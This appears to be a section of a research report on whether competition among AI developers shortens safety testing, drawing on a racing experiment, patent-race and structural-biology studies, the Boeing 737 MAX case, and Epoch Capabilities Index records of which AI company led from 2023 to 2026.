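For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In each round, both companies chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then saw each other's choice, earnings, progress and risk. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps, and each choice earned the amounts worked out above. The race had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it lasted nine rounds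 on average.

The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. Winning and tied companies, but not losing ones, then risked a setback that would cost them all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the company's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

With a maximum of 60%, a nine-round race pays a player these amounts on average:

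| Player's moves | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always Safe | 59 units | 5 units |
| Always Unsafe | 49 units | 27 units |

Each player does better by matching the other, and both do best if both play Safe. But participants could mix their moves. Against a rival that always played Safe, a player who chose Unsafe once would win by half a step with a 7% risk of a setback, and would earn about 103 units on average. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, players are similarly tempted to be slightly less careful than a rival.

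From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found practically no difference. They added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices may therefore partly reflect who took part. The difference is not statistically significant in a regression that accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

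Attitude to risk didn't predict behaviour either. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. People who picked riskier gambles were, if anything, very slightly less likely to play Unsafe.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. At that ratio, someone with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe would have a 65% chance. But in the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

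The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind raised a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by 34%, a result that only just passes the 5% test. The effects in the other three situations follow from the same regression:

| Own last move | Rival's last move | Change in the odds of Unsafe for each step further behind |
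|---|---|---:|
| Safe | Safe | +34% |
| Safe | Unsafe | +8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | −16% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −19% |

Most decisions fall in the bottom two rows, because participants played Unsafe more than half the time. In a simpler regression with a single effect of position, players who were behind chose Unsafe slightly less often, though this could easily be chance. One likely reason is that people who like taking risks play Unsafe repeatedly and so get ahead. Winners did play Unsafe more often than losers on average.

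It's also hard to tell whether participants who chose Unsafe when behind were trying to catch up or responding to how the rival had behaved several rounds earlier. Progress involved no luck, so a player could fall behind only if the rival had chosen Unsafe more often. AI companies, by contrast, can fall behind simply because a rival has done better research.

The rules encouraged the losing player to take risks. Losers never suffered a setback, so a player with no hope of winning gained 1.4 units from every Unsafe move at no risk. A company in second place, by contrast, could still face lawsuits if its model caused harm. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the results can't show whether people would be more careful when their choices endangered others. Participants also made each decision alone, within two minutes, for a £2 prize.

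### Who invested more in laboratory patent races

Patent-race experiments show more clearly how players' effort changes with the gap between them and whether leaders work harder than followers, as most of the models predict.

*Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model and found only limited support for it. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind. Tied players invested more as they neared the finish, as predicted, but this may only reflect a general tendency to invest more as the race went on. A widening gap didn't bring the race close to a monopoly, although the theory predicts that the follower will eventually stop competing.

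The players in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* behaved closer to what theory predicts. In each round, 94 participants chose how much to invest in a race to 16 points, with a prize worth 5 Canadian dollars. One point cost 5 cents and two points cost 20 cents, and if both players invested, each received a bonus point. The theory predicts, as the 1983 observation-delay model does, that a follower two or more points behind will quit and the leader will slow to one point a round.

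| Gap, in points | Followers who invested nothing | Followers who made the highest investment | Leaders who made the highest investment |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 73% |
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 44% |
| 4 | 53% | 31% | 51% |

Both players competed much harder at these gaps than they should have. Followers gave up gradually as the gap grew, and at gaps of five points or more they invested nothing 94% of the time. Across all positions, 62% of choices matched the theory's predictions, and the match improved with practice. Players who started with a lead won about 95% of the time, so the followers' extra effort mostly cost them money without changing the winner.

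Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, studied races with several prizes and no fixed end. In theory, tiny changes to the rules should determine whether the players keep competing or one of them settles into the lead. Participants' behaviour changed far less than the theory predicted, and in most versions one player became entrenched as leader. The researchers could explain much of this by assuming that people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. A 2008 version of the paper also reported that investment was highest when rivals were close. If close rivals invest most but one of them still tends to pull away, these experiments contain few of the repeated lead changes typical of frontier AI.

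In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) assigned starting positions at random, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a position from the traits of the players who end up in it. A player who was ahead earned 200 points per period, and one who was behind earned nothing. Players could invest points for a chance of moving up one step. The cost rose steeply with the chance, and an extra 50% chance cost 150 points. Level players split the 200 points in one treatment and earned nothing in the other, where competition between them was therefore fiercer.

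Fiercer competition led tied players to invest more and players who were behind to invest less. Catching up was worth less to a player who would earn nothing once tied. Fiercer competition cut investment by players who were behind by 42% when the game was likely to end soon and by 20% when it was likely to continue.

The expected length of the game also had its own effect on investment. Each game had either a 10% or an 80% chance of ending after each period. When the game was likely to continue, level players paid for a chance of success about nine percentage points higher than when it was likely to end, and laggards paid for one about six points higher. Players therefore invested less in a position they expected to enjoy only briefly, as the smaller-prize hypothesis predicts. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the end of the game stopped both players' earnings, whereas a company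 that loses first place can try to win it back.

### Behind more often, but by less

Even if players who are behind take more risks, frequent lead changes don't necessarily make a race more dangerous. In a race between two companies, one is always behind unless they are level, so frequent lead changes divide the time spent behind more evenly without adding to the total. They also tend to occur when the gap between the companies is smaller. The effect on safety therefore depends on how both companies' behaviour varies with the size of the gap.

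The table shows three possible patterns, with invented figures for how often each player chooses Unsafe.

| Pattern | Gap of one step: follower, leader | Gap of three steps: follower, leader | Total risk-taking when gaps are smaller |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Follower takes more risk and leader takes less, in proportion to the gap | 55%, 45% | 65%, 35% | Unchanged |
| Follower takes more risk only when far behind | 50%, 50% | 70%, 50% | Lower |
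| Follower tries hardest when close and gives up when far behind | 70%, 50% | 50%, 50% | Higher |

The July 2026 data don't show which pattern is right. The main regression assumes that each step has the same proportional effect on the odds, so it can't detect a point at which followers suddenly change their behaviour. Fernández Domingos and Han write that participants seemed more likely to play Unsafe once they had fallen far enough behind, which would match the second pattern, but they don't estimate how far that is. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* measures behaviour at each gap, and its results resemble the third pattern. But its participants chose how much to spend, and a follower who spends more to catch up isn't necessarily less careful.

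None of these analyses tests whether the number of earlier lead changes affects behaviour when the gap is the same. The July 2026 game was also too short for many lead changes. A player could gain at most half a step per round, so going from half a step behind to half a step ahead took at least two of about nine rounds. A better test would let players choose between Safe and Unsafe in a longer race, and use random breakthroughs to vary both the size of the gap and how often the lead changes.

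## What other competitive fields show about speed and quality

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than the second. Their careers depend on these races, so they have much more at stake than participants in a laboratory game. They also leave unusually good records, because nearly all deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that dates each project and scores every structure with the same software. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to test whether competition makes scientists work faster and produce worse results.

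### Why important proteins attract hasty work

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same protein, and neither can see how far the other has got. A project is worth P × Q(m), where P is the protein's importance and Q(m) is the quality of the work after m months. The first to publish gets a share a of that value and the second gets a smaller share b. The chance that a rival exists is g, and the rival may have started up to w months earlier or later. If both scientists behave alike, each should publish once the improvement from further work falls to:

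Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + g(a − b) / (2wA)

The left side is the rate at which extra time improves quality, as a fraction of the quality so far. On the right, r is the discount rate and A is the average share a scientist can expect, a − g(a − b)/2.

Suppose a scientist is certain to have a rival who started within a year of her, and the second team to publish gets 79% as much credit as the first. Ignoring discounting, she should publish when another month would improve the work by less than about 1%. If the second team got no credit, the threshold would be 8.3%, so she would publish much sooner. If the second team got 79% but the chance of a rival were only 10%, the threshold would be about 0.1%.

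The 79% figure is realistic for citations, since papers that come second receive 21% fewer than those that come first, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). They are also nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), an earlier paper by Hill and Stein, found that races to publish first are not winner-take-all.

P does not appear in the formula because its two effects cancel. When a protein is more important, scientists risk more by waiting, but the extra time also improves more valuable work. Scientists still rush their work on important proteins because more of them pursue those proteins, which raises g. If AI developers face a similar choice, a bigger market wouldn't by itself make them hurry, but it would if it drew in more rivals or widened the gap between first and second place.

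### How much faster and how much worse

Hill and Stein count a structure as part of a race if two teams worked on the same or a very similar protein at the same time, and the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. About 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories meet this definition. But a scientist may rush for fear of a rival who never appears, so the main analysis uses the protein's importance instead of observed races. To measure importance, they predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein.

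They then compared proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of this ranking. The more important proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished their structures two and a half months sooner, and the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. For resolution, which measures how fine a detail the X-ray data can show, a drop of that size is about 0.35 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). That would push a typical structure just past one guideline's limit for drug design.

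Adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of how hard a protein is to work on, reduced the estimated loss of quality for important proteins by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also compared other laboratories with structural-genomics groups, which have less reason to hurry. These publicly funded teams try to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If quality fell only because important proteins are harder to work on, it should fall just as much at these groups as elsewhere. It fell by about 0.3 standard deviations at the structural-genomics groups and by 0.4 more at other laboratories.

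| Comparison | Difference in time | Difference in quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Important and unimportant proteins, ordinary laboratories | 2.5 months less | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, beyond the change at structural-genomics groups | 4 months less | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins and those of other species | 2 months less | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
| Scientists told to imagine that a rival was very likely or very unlikely | 6 months less | 3.4% fewer planned checks |

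The second row is probably the best estimate of competition's effect, but it could be too low, because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first. The times are less certain than the quality scores because they exclude the months scientists spend growing crystals. When Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, the difference in quality remained, but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

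Structural-genomics groups took seven months on average to deposit a structure, while other laboratories took twenty, mostly because the others usually wrote a paper first. Comparing the times alone would have made the structural-genomics groups look hasty. Comparing two AI companies' testing times could mislead in the same way, so a change in one company's own testing time is more informative.

### Rivals who never appear

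The most direct comparison gives the weakest result. Scientists finished structures that were in a race about five months sooner than others, but the quality was practically the same. Hill and Stein argue that the number of races is a poor measure of how much competition scientists expected. They therefore also compared human proteins, which are more often in a race because of their medical uses, with proteins from other species. Human proteins were only 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, but their quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower. Either scientists expected much more competition over human proteins than the small difference in races suggests, or human proteins differ in some other way that lowers quality.

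The survey makes the first explanation more plausible. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project of their own and estimate the chance that another team was working on something very similar. Those who imagined a project for a medium-impact journal said 57%, and those who imagined one for a top journal said 72%. Both figures are far above the 8% of structures that ended up in a late-stage race, although the survey used a looser definition of a rival.

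If AI developers shorten their tests because a rival might launch, they will do so even in months when no rival does. A study that compares tests that ended just before a rival's launch with other tests would then understate how much competition shortens testing.

In another part of the survey, scientists who imagined that a rival was very likely planned to finish in 11 months, while those who imagined that a rival was unlikely planned to take 17. The first group still planned almost as many checks as the second, with somewhat larger cuts to repeating key experiments and running extra ones. So a large cut in time may not mean an equally large cut in checking, though scientists may be reluctant to admit which checks they would skip. Only about a tenth of the biologists who received the survey completed it. Hill and Stein found similar patterns in most of the other fields they surveyed.

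Other scientists eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and each new attempt usually had to start from scratch. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

Structural biologists once had a custom that reduced the pressure. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it alone to finish the work. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. It is a rare example of competitors giving one another time to work without a law requiring it, but it gives little reason to expect such arrangements to survive the arrival of many new competitors.

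This evidence is about competition in general. Researchers compete only once over each protein, and the winner keeps the credit permanently, so the data can't show what happens when rivals keep overtaking one another.

### Disk drives and processors

Makers of hard disk drives often overtook one another in how much data they could store in a given space. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that firms behind the leader innovated more than the leader did. This fits models like Reinganum's, in which the incumbent has little reason to replace its own product, better than it fits the patent-race models in which the leader works hardest.

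Trailing firms might innovate more simply because catching up is easier than advancing the frontier. Lerner adjusted for technological opportunity, firms' access to finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. Lerner found that the pattern was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and in periods with many entrants. Rivalry with particular competitors probably mattered less in both cases, which supports the idea that rivalry was part of the cause.

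The economist Mitsuru Igami examined why established disk-drive makers were slower than entrants to adopt new technology between 1981 and 1998. The established makers had lower costs and strong reasons to act before their rivals. But new drives would take sales from their old ones, and this explains at least 51% of the difference in timing. AI companies regularly replace their own recent models, so this reluctance seems weaker among them.

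Intel and AMD are an even closer comparison. Between 1993 and 2004 they sold 95% of the processors in personal computers, released new ones nearly every quarter, and took turns holding the technological lead. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, fitted a model of this market to 48 quarters of data on prices, sales, costs and processor speeds. When they simulated the market without AMD, processors improved 4.2% faster, but prices were 50% higher, leaving consumers $12 billion a year worse off overall.

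Intel would have innovated more without AMD because processors are durable, so Intel had to compete with the ones people already owned. In 2004, 82% of computer purchases were replacements. Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer's old processor is worth $300 to her, a new one from Intel is worth $400, and each costs $50 to make. Without AMD, Intel can charge up to $100 for the new processor and earn $50. If AMD sells a processor worth $380 to her at cost, Intel can charge only $70 and earn $20. Intel has to improve its product to earn anything from her in either case, but it earns more from the improvement without a rival.

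The result reverses if enough customers are buying their first computer, because a monopolist can sell to them without improving anything. It also reversed when Goettler and Gordon ignored durability. Two firms innovated more than one when copying was moderately easy, but less when it was very easy or impossible.

The main weakness of the 4.2% estimate is that it depends on the model's assumptions about how Intel would behave without AMD, which nobody has observed. The estimate probably doesn't apply to AI, where customers mostly pay for a month's access or for each use and can't keep an old model as they would keep a processor. Many customers are also new. Both differences make it more likely that rivalry speeds up AI development. Models that users can download and run themselves are an exception, because users can keep them much as they would a processor.

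Neither industry study measures whether faster innovation led to more faults. Goettler and Gordon measure quality by speed, so a faster but less reliable processor would count as better. The studies therefore offer evidence on how hard firms compete to improve their products, but not on whether they test them less.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX while competing with the Airbus A320neo. Two of the new aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time, and most pilots had not known that the software existed.

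The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concludes that cost, schedule and production pressures undermined the aircraft's safety. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The evidence for the report's claims about pressure varies greatly in strength.

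| Claim | Main support in the report's summary and history of Boeing |
|---|---|
| Senior managers kept a clock that counted down to major milestones | Interview with the programme's former head |
| In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours of work from one type of testing on the aircraft's electronics | Internal Boeing presentation |
| In 2013 managers rejected an extra check on airspeed readings, partly because of its cost | Internal emails |
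| Competition with the A320neo put Boeing under great financial pressure | *New York Times* reporting |
| A 1997 merger made Boeing care more about profit than engineering | Opinions of observers and of current and former employees |

The first three rows are well documented, but they don't show that the pressure caused the crashes. The missing hours of testing might not have revealed the fault in MCAS. Managers also put countdown clocks on projects that go well, and people investigate a project's schedule much more closely after a disaster. Without a comparison group like the one Hill and Stein had, the case can't show how much the pressure reduced the aircraft's safety.

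Commentators also tend to combine pressures that arose at different times. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the factory, warned a senior manager in June 2018 that production pressure was harming quality and safety. His warning is good evidence of haste in building the aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the design more than a year earlier.

The evidence suggests that cost influenced the design at least as much as speed did. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to introduce the MAX without simulator training for their pilots. Managers rejected the airspeed check partly because it could have required that training. In June 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because calling it new might have meant more certification work and training. Boeing was trying to keep the aircraft cheap for its customers, which it could have done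 without hurrying. An AI developer might likewise weaken a safeguard because customers find it annoying, even if the launch is months away.

Certification didn't prevent any of this. A draft FAA review after the first crash found that Boeing had complied with the rules. The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to check much of the work, and 39% of those who responded to a 2016 survey reported undue pressure.

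### How far the comparisons apply to AI

AI developers can measure a rival's released models, as Intel and AMD could test each other's processors. But like structural biologists, they can't see what a rival is about to release. A developer may therefore know exactly how far behind it is today and still have to guess how long it can safely spend on testing.

The quality of an AI company's safety work is also hard to see. Customers can compare two models' speed and coding ability in an afternoon, but they can't easily tell which company tested more thoroughly. Airlines had a similar problem with the Boeing 737 MAX. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the plane's MCAS software in a simulator, and Boeing didn't have to tell its customers. If buyers can't see a difference in safety, a company earns less from spending on it.

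The rewards for coming first last longer in some of these fields than in others. A scientist keeps the credit for a discovery permanently. Boeing could win orders for years of deliveries, such as the 201 MAX aircraft that Lion Air ordered in 2011. An AI company may be ahead for only a few weeks, and if its customers then leave, it has less reason to rush than a scientist or Boeing.

Boeing, however, needed a certificate before it could sell the aircraft, and it faced lawsuits around the world when the aircraft failed. AI developers mostly judge for themselves when a model is ready, and accidents are harder to trace to a particular flaw in a model. Weaker checks would tend to produce more shortcuts under the same pressure. But certification also gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as nothing new. AI safety policies that require stronger protections above a capability threshold could likewise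 tempt a developer to report that its model falls below it.

AI differs from these other fields most in its product cycles. Boeing spent more than five years developing the MAX, and regulators then grounded it for at least 18 months while Boeing worked on the faults. An AI company can often correct a model on its own servers within days, though it can't correct copies that users have already downloaded. Quick fixes limit the damage from some mistakes, but they also make it more attractive to release early and fix problems later.

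## How often the lead has changed since GPT-4

Epoch AI's median lead of seven weeks is for individual models. Companies have mostly held first place for longer, because the company already ahead often releases the next leading model. Both durations depend on how Epoch measures capability, since many new leaders beat the previous one by only a point or two.

### How Epoch measures capability

No single benchmark can track the lead for long. Once the best models answer almost everything correctly, the benchmark no longer separates them, and testers move on to something harder. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts old and new benchmarks on one scale by estimating each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, which in simplified form is:

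expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose, using invented figures, that a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a k of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. The expected score rises by less than two percentage points from 170 to 180, so this benchmark would be of little use for telling which of two models in that range was better.

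The calculation infers each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. If models that do well elsewhere fail a benchmark, it is treated as hard, and a good score on it counts for more. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task would take a person if a model can complete it half the time. At that rate, a one-point lead corresponds to a time horizon about 15% longer.

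Some of the benchmark scores come from the developers, who may report only flattering ones. Epoch tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, but it can't do much about developers that train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI, and every new result can slightly change the ECIs of older models.

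### Lead spells by model

Epoch AI measures a lead as the number of days from a model's release to the release of the next model with a higher score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. Seventeen models led from then through June 2026. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of these leads, at 98 days.

GPT-4's year-long lead may partly be the result of a missing score. Epoch's data contain no ECI for the version of GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released in November 2023. The April 2024 version scored 1.8 points more than GPT-4. If the November version was also better, GPT-4 itself led for only about eight months, although OpenAI still led for the full year.

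The big change came in early 2024, when other companies caught up with GPT-4, and leads haven't become steadily shorter since. Claude 3 Opus and the two OpenAI models that followed it each led for 34 to 40 days. The next three leaders held the lead for 84 to 98 days, and those that lost it after March 2025 had held it for 22 to 61 days.

The table shows the leaders from August 2025 to June 2026, using Epoch's scores as of August 2026.

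| Model | Company | Took first place | ECI | Days in first place | Type of lead change |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | 61 | Self-replacement |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | October 7, 2025 | 150.5 | 42 | Self-replacement |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | 153.4 | 23 | Leapfrogging |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 154.7 | 56 | Leapfrogging |
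| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | 28 | Self-replacement |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 5, 2026 | 157.9 | 49 | Self-replacement |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 23, 2026 | 161.3 | 68 by June 30 | Self-replacement |

The lead changed seven times, and the median completed lead lasted six and a half weeks. But only two of those changes moved first place to a different company. In the other five, the leading company replaced its own model.

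### Lead spells by company

The same data give a very different picture when consecutive leaders from one company count as a single lead.

| Company | Period in first place | Days |
|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 194 |
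| Google | March to April 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November to December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 onwards | 201 by June 30, 2026 |

The Decoder wrote that the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024. Counting only changes between companies, it changed hands eight times. OpenAI was in first place for 80% of the time from February 2024 to the end of June 2026, and each time it lost the lead, it regained it within 12 weeks. The median completed lead for a company lasted 72 days.

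The earlier estimate that leading is worth about five weeks of extra profit treated every new leading model as a change of company. Since February 2024, OpenAI had lost the lead three times in 683 days of leading, or 0.031 times a week. Anthropic and Google, counted as one rival, had lost it four times in 169 days, or 0.166 times a week. When the two sides lose the lead at different rates, the prize for leading is the weekly extra profit divided by the sum of those rates, ignoring discounting, which again comes to about five weeks of extra profit. OpenAI's leads lasted much longer than seven weeks, but it lost little profit by falling behind because it soon regained first place. Seven losses are too few for a precise estimate, but I see no reason in them to think the prize is much larger.

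When the leader replaces its own top model, companies that are behind still face pressure, because the score they have to beat goes up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.3, which would have been enough for first place until March 5, 2026, but Anthropic released it six weeks later, on April 16. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 158.3, which would have been enough until April 23, but it came out five weeks later, on May 28.

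An even closer case came on February 5, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. Both models beat the previous leader, and OpenAI's scored 0.3 points higher than Anthropic's. Anthropic would have led if it had launched a few days earlier. These margins are all under half a point, and we can't tell from release dates why a company launched when it did. But a follower in this position could reasonably believe that a month's delay would keep it from taking the lead, and the compression hypothesis depends on that belief.

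The two companies seem to have competed more closely since June. Lee reported ECIs of 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If the three were released in the order of their scores, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each took the lead from the other company. According to Mantell and Stewart, when Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied in October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was one point behind.

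Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and later that month it was tied for first on the index with GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's long leads in 2025 may be a poor guide to late 2026. Hong found that neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees on real work tasks, so a model can rank first without being able to do everything a customer wants.

### How much the record depends on small differences

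In the August data, the error range for each leader's score overlaps with the next leader's. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro's range is 152.2 to 161.4, and GPT-5.3 Codex's is 153.8 to 164.1. If a lead change counted only when the ranges didn't overlap, GPT-5 would have led for 259 days, until GPT-5.5 Pro arrived.

That test is too strict, because the models are scored on many of the same benchmarks and their errors tend to move together. Epoch AI used a better method to compare open and closed models. It repeatedly drew random samples of the benchmark results, recalculated every model's ECI each time, and counted how often one model beat another. Epoch hasn't published a full list of leads using this method, but it expects that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads.

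Recalculating the index can also change who led. In the June scores that ProPakistani reported, Claude Fable 5 moved one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, which had led for 47 days. This ended OpenAI's latest lead after 180 days and put Anthropic in first place for the first time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The recalculated August scores removed Claude Fable 5's lead and showed GPT-5.5 Pro still ahead on June 30.

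Google's time in first place depends just as much on which set of scores is used. In an older set, which Epoch AI used to compare the United States and China, Gemini 3 Pro is almost two points ahead of GPT-5.2, so Google's lead of November 2025 wouldn't have ended in December. In the scores from Epoch's open-weight comparison, which covers models up to May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.7 points ahead of GPT-5.3 Codex. That would put Google in first place again from February 19 to March 5, 2026. In the August data, Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.8 points behind GPT-5.3 Codex and never leads.

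Requiring a minimum margin would remove some of the doubtful lead changes, but the result would also depend on the margin chosen. If a new leader had to win by at least one point, GPT-5 Pro would drop out of the table and nothing else would change. If it had to win by two, GPT-5.2 Pro would drop out as well, and Google's lead would last 79 days instead of 23.

The scores available at the time may be more useful than the corrected ones for studying safety investment. In June, Fable 5 appeared to be ahead, and Anthropic and OpenAI could react only to what they knew then. Epoch's lead spells apply later scores to earlier dates, so they are better for measuring how capability progressed than for explaining why a company hurried.

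### Other rankings

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index based on ten tests of economically useful tasks. The leader on this index has sometimes differed from the leader on the ECI. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 in 2026, the model took first place on the Intelligence Index with 61 points, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. But Smol AI, a newsletter, reported that the model's ECI was 159, two points below Fable 5's.

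The rankings differed again in November. Voss (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* that Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and biology, which they chose because they expect AI to be most valuable there. They also found GPT-6.2 Astra was poor at software engineering.

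Disagreements like these make it hard to say exactly when the lead changed, and they probably make each change matter less. A company that drops to second place on one index can often advertise first place on another. A customer who mainly needs help with programming has little reason to switch when a rival company sets a new record in mathematics.

Safeguards can also affect a model's rank. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Fable 5's protections interfered with independent tests. When the model refused a flagged request, evaluators could either count a failure or send the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks. If the older model's success rate on those tasks were 20 percentage points lower, the overall rate would fall by 1.6 points. Leads are narrow enough that a loss of that size could move a company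 out of first place. This might tempt some developers to loosen their safeguards, even when their underlying model is the best available.

### How often each company releases a model

The more often a company releases models, the sooner it gets another chance at first place. The average gap between major releases depends heavily on which models count as major, and there is no agreed definition. The table uses release dates in Epoch's August data, from June 2025 for Google and from August 2025 for the others.

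| Company | Main models | Average gap | Other models added | Average gap with them |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 | 65 days | GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and Fable 5 | 62 days | Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 39 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 130 days | Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash | 87 days |

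Neither count is clearly right. Leaving out GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex would exclude two models that took first place. GPT-5.1 belongs on any list of main models, yet it scored slightly lower than GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a mid-sized model, but it scored higher than any earlier Claude. Someone could easily make releases appear to speed up by counting small models only in the later period.

With the definition held constant, Anthropic did speed up. The gaps between its Opus models fell from 111 days to 73, 70 and then 42, and Fable 5 followed 12 days after the last Opus model. OpenAI's gaps between main models were 98, 28, 84 and 49 days, with no clear trend. Google had only two gaps, of 166 and 93 days.

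The smaller-prize hypothesis depends partly on these gaps between launches. A company that expects to launch again in two months gives up less by missing one turn in the lead than a company that has to wait four months. On this count, Google has more reason to rush the release of a finished Pro model than OpenAI or Anthropic has to rush one of theirs. A company with shorter gaps may still test each model just as much, since it can test one while it trains the next.

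### Models that the public can't use

Epoch ranks only models with enough public results, and it notes in its open-weight comparison that leading companies don't always release their best models. A company might hold a model back for safety reasons, because it costs too much to run, or to keep rivals from learning about it. A company can therefore lead the public rankings while a rival has a better unreleased model.

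When Google first took the lead, OpenAI clearly had an unreleased model that was at least close to taking first place. OpenAI had announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but didn't release it until April 16, 2025. Google took first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and held it for 22 days, until OpenAI released o3, which scored 2.2 points higher. OpenAI may have improved o3 in the 117 days between announcement and release, so the December version wasn't necessarily better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

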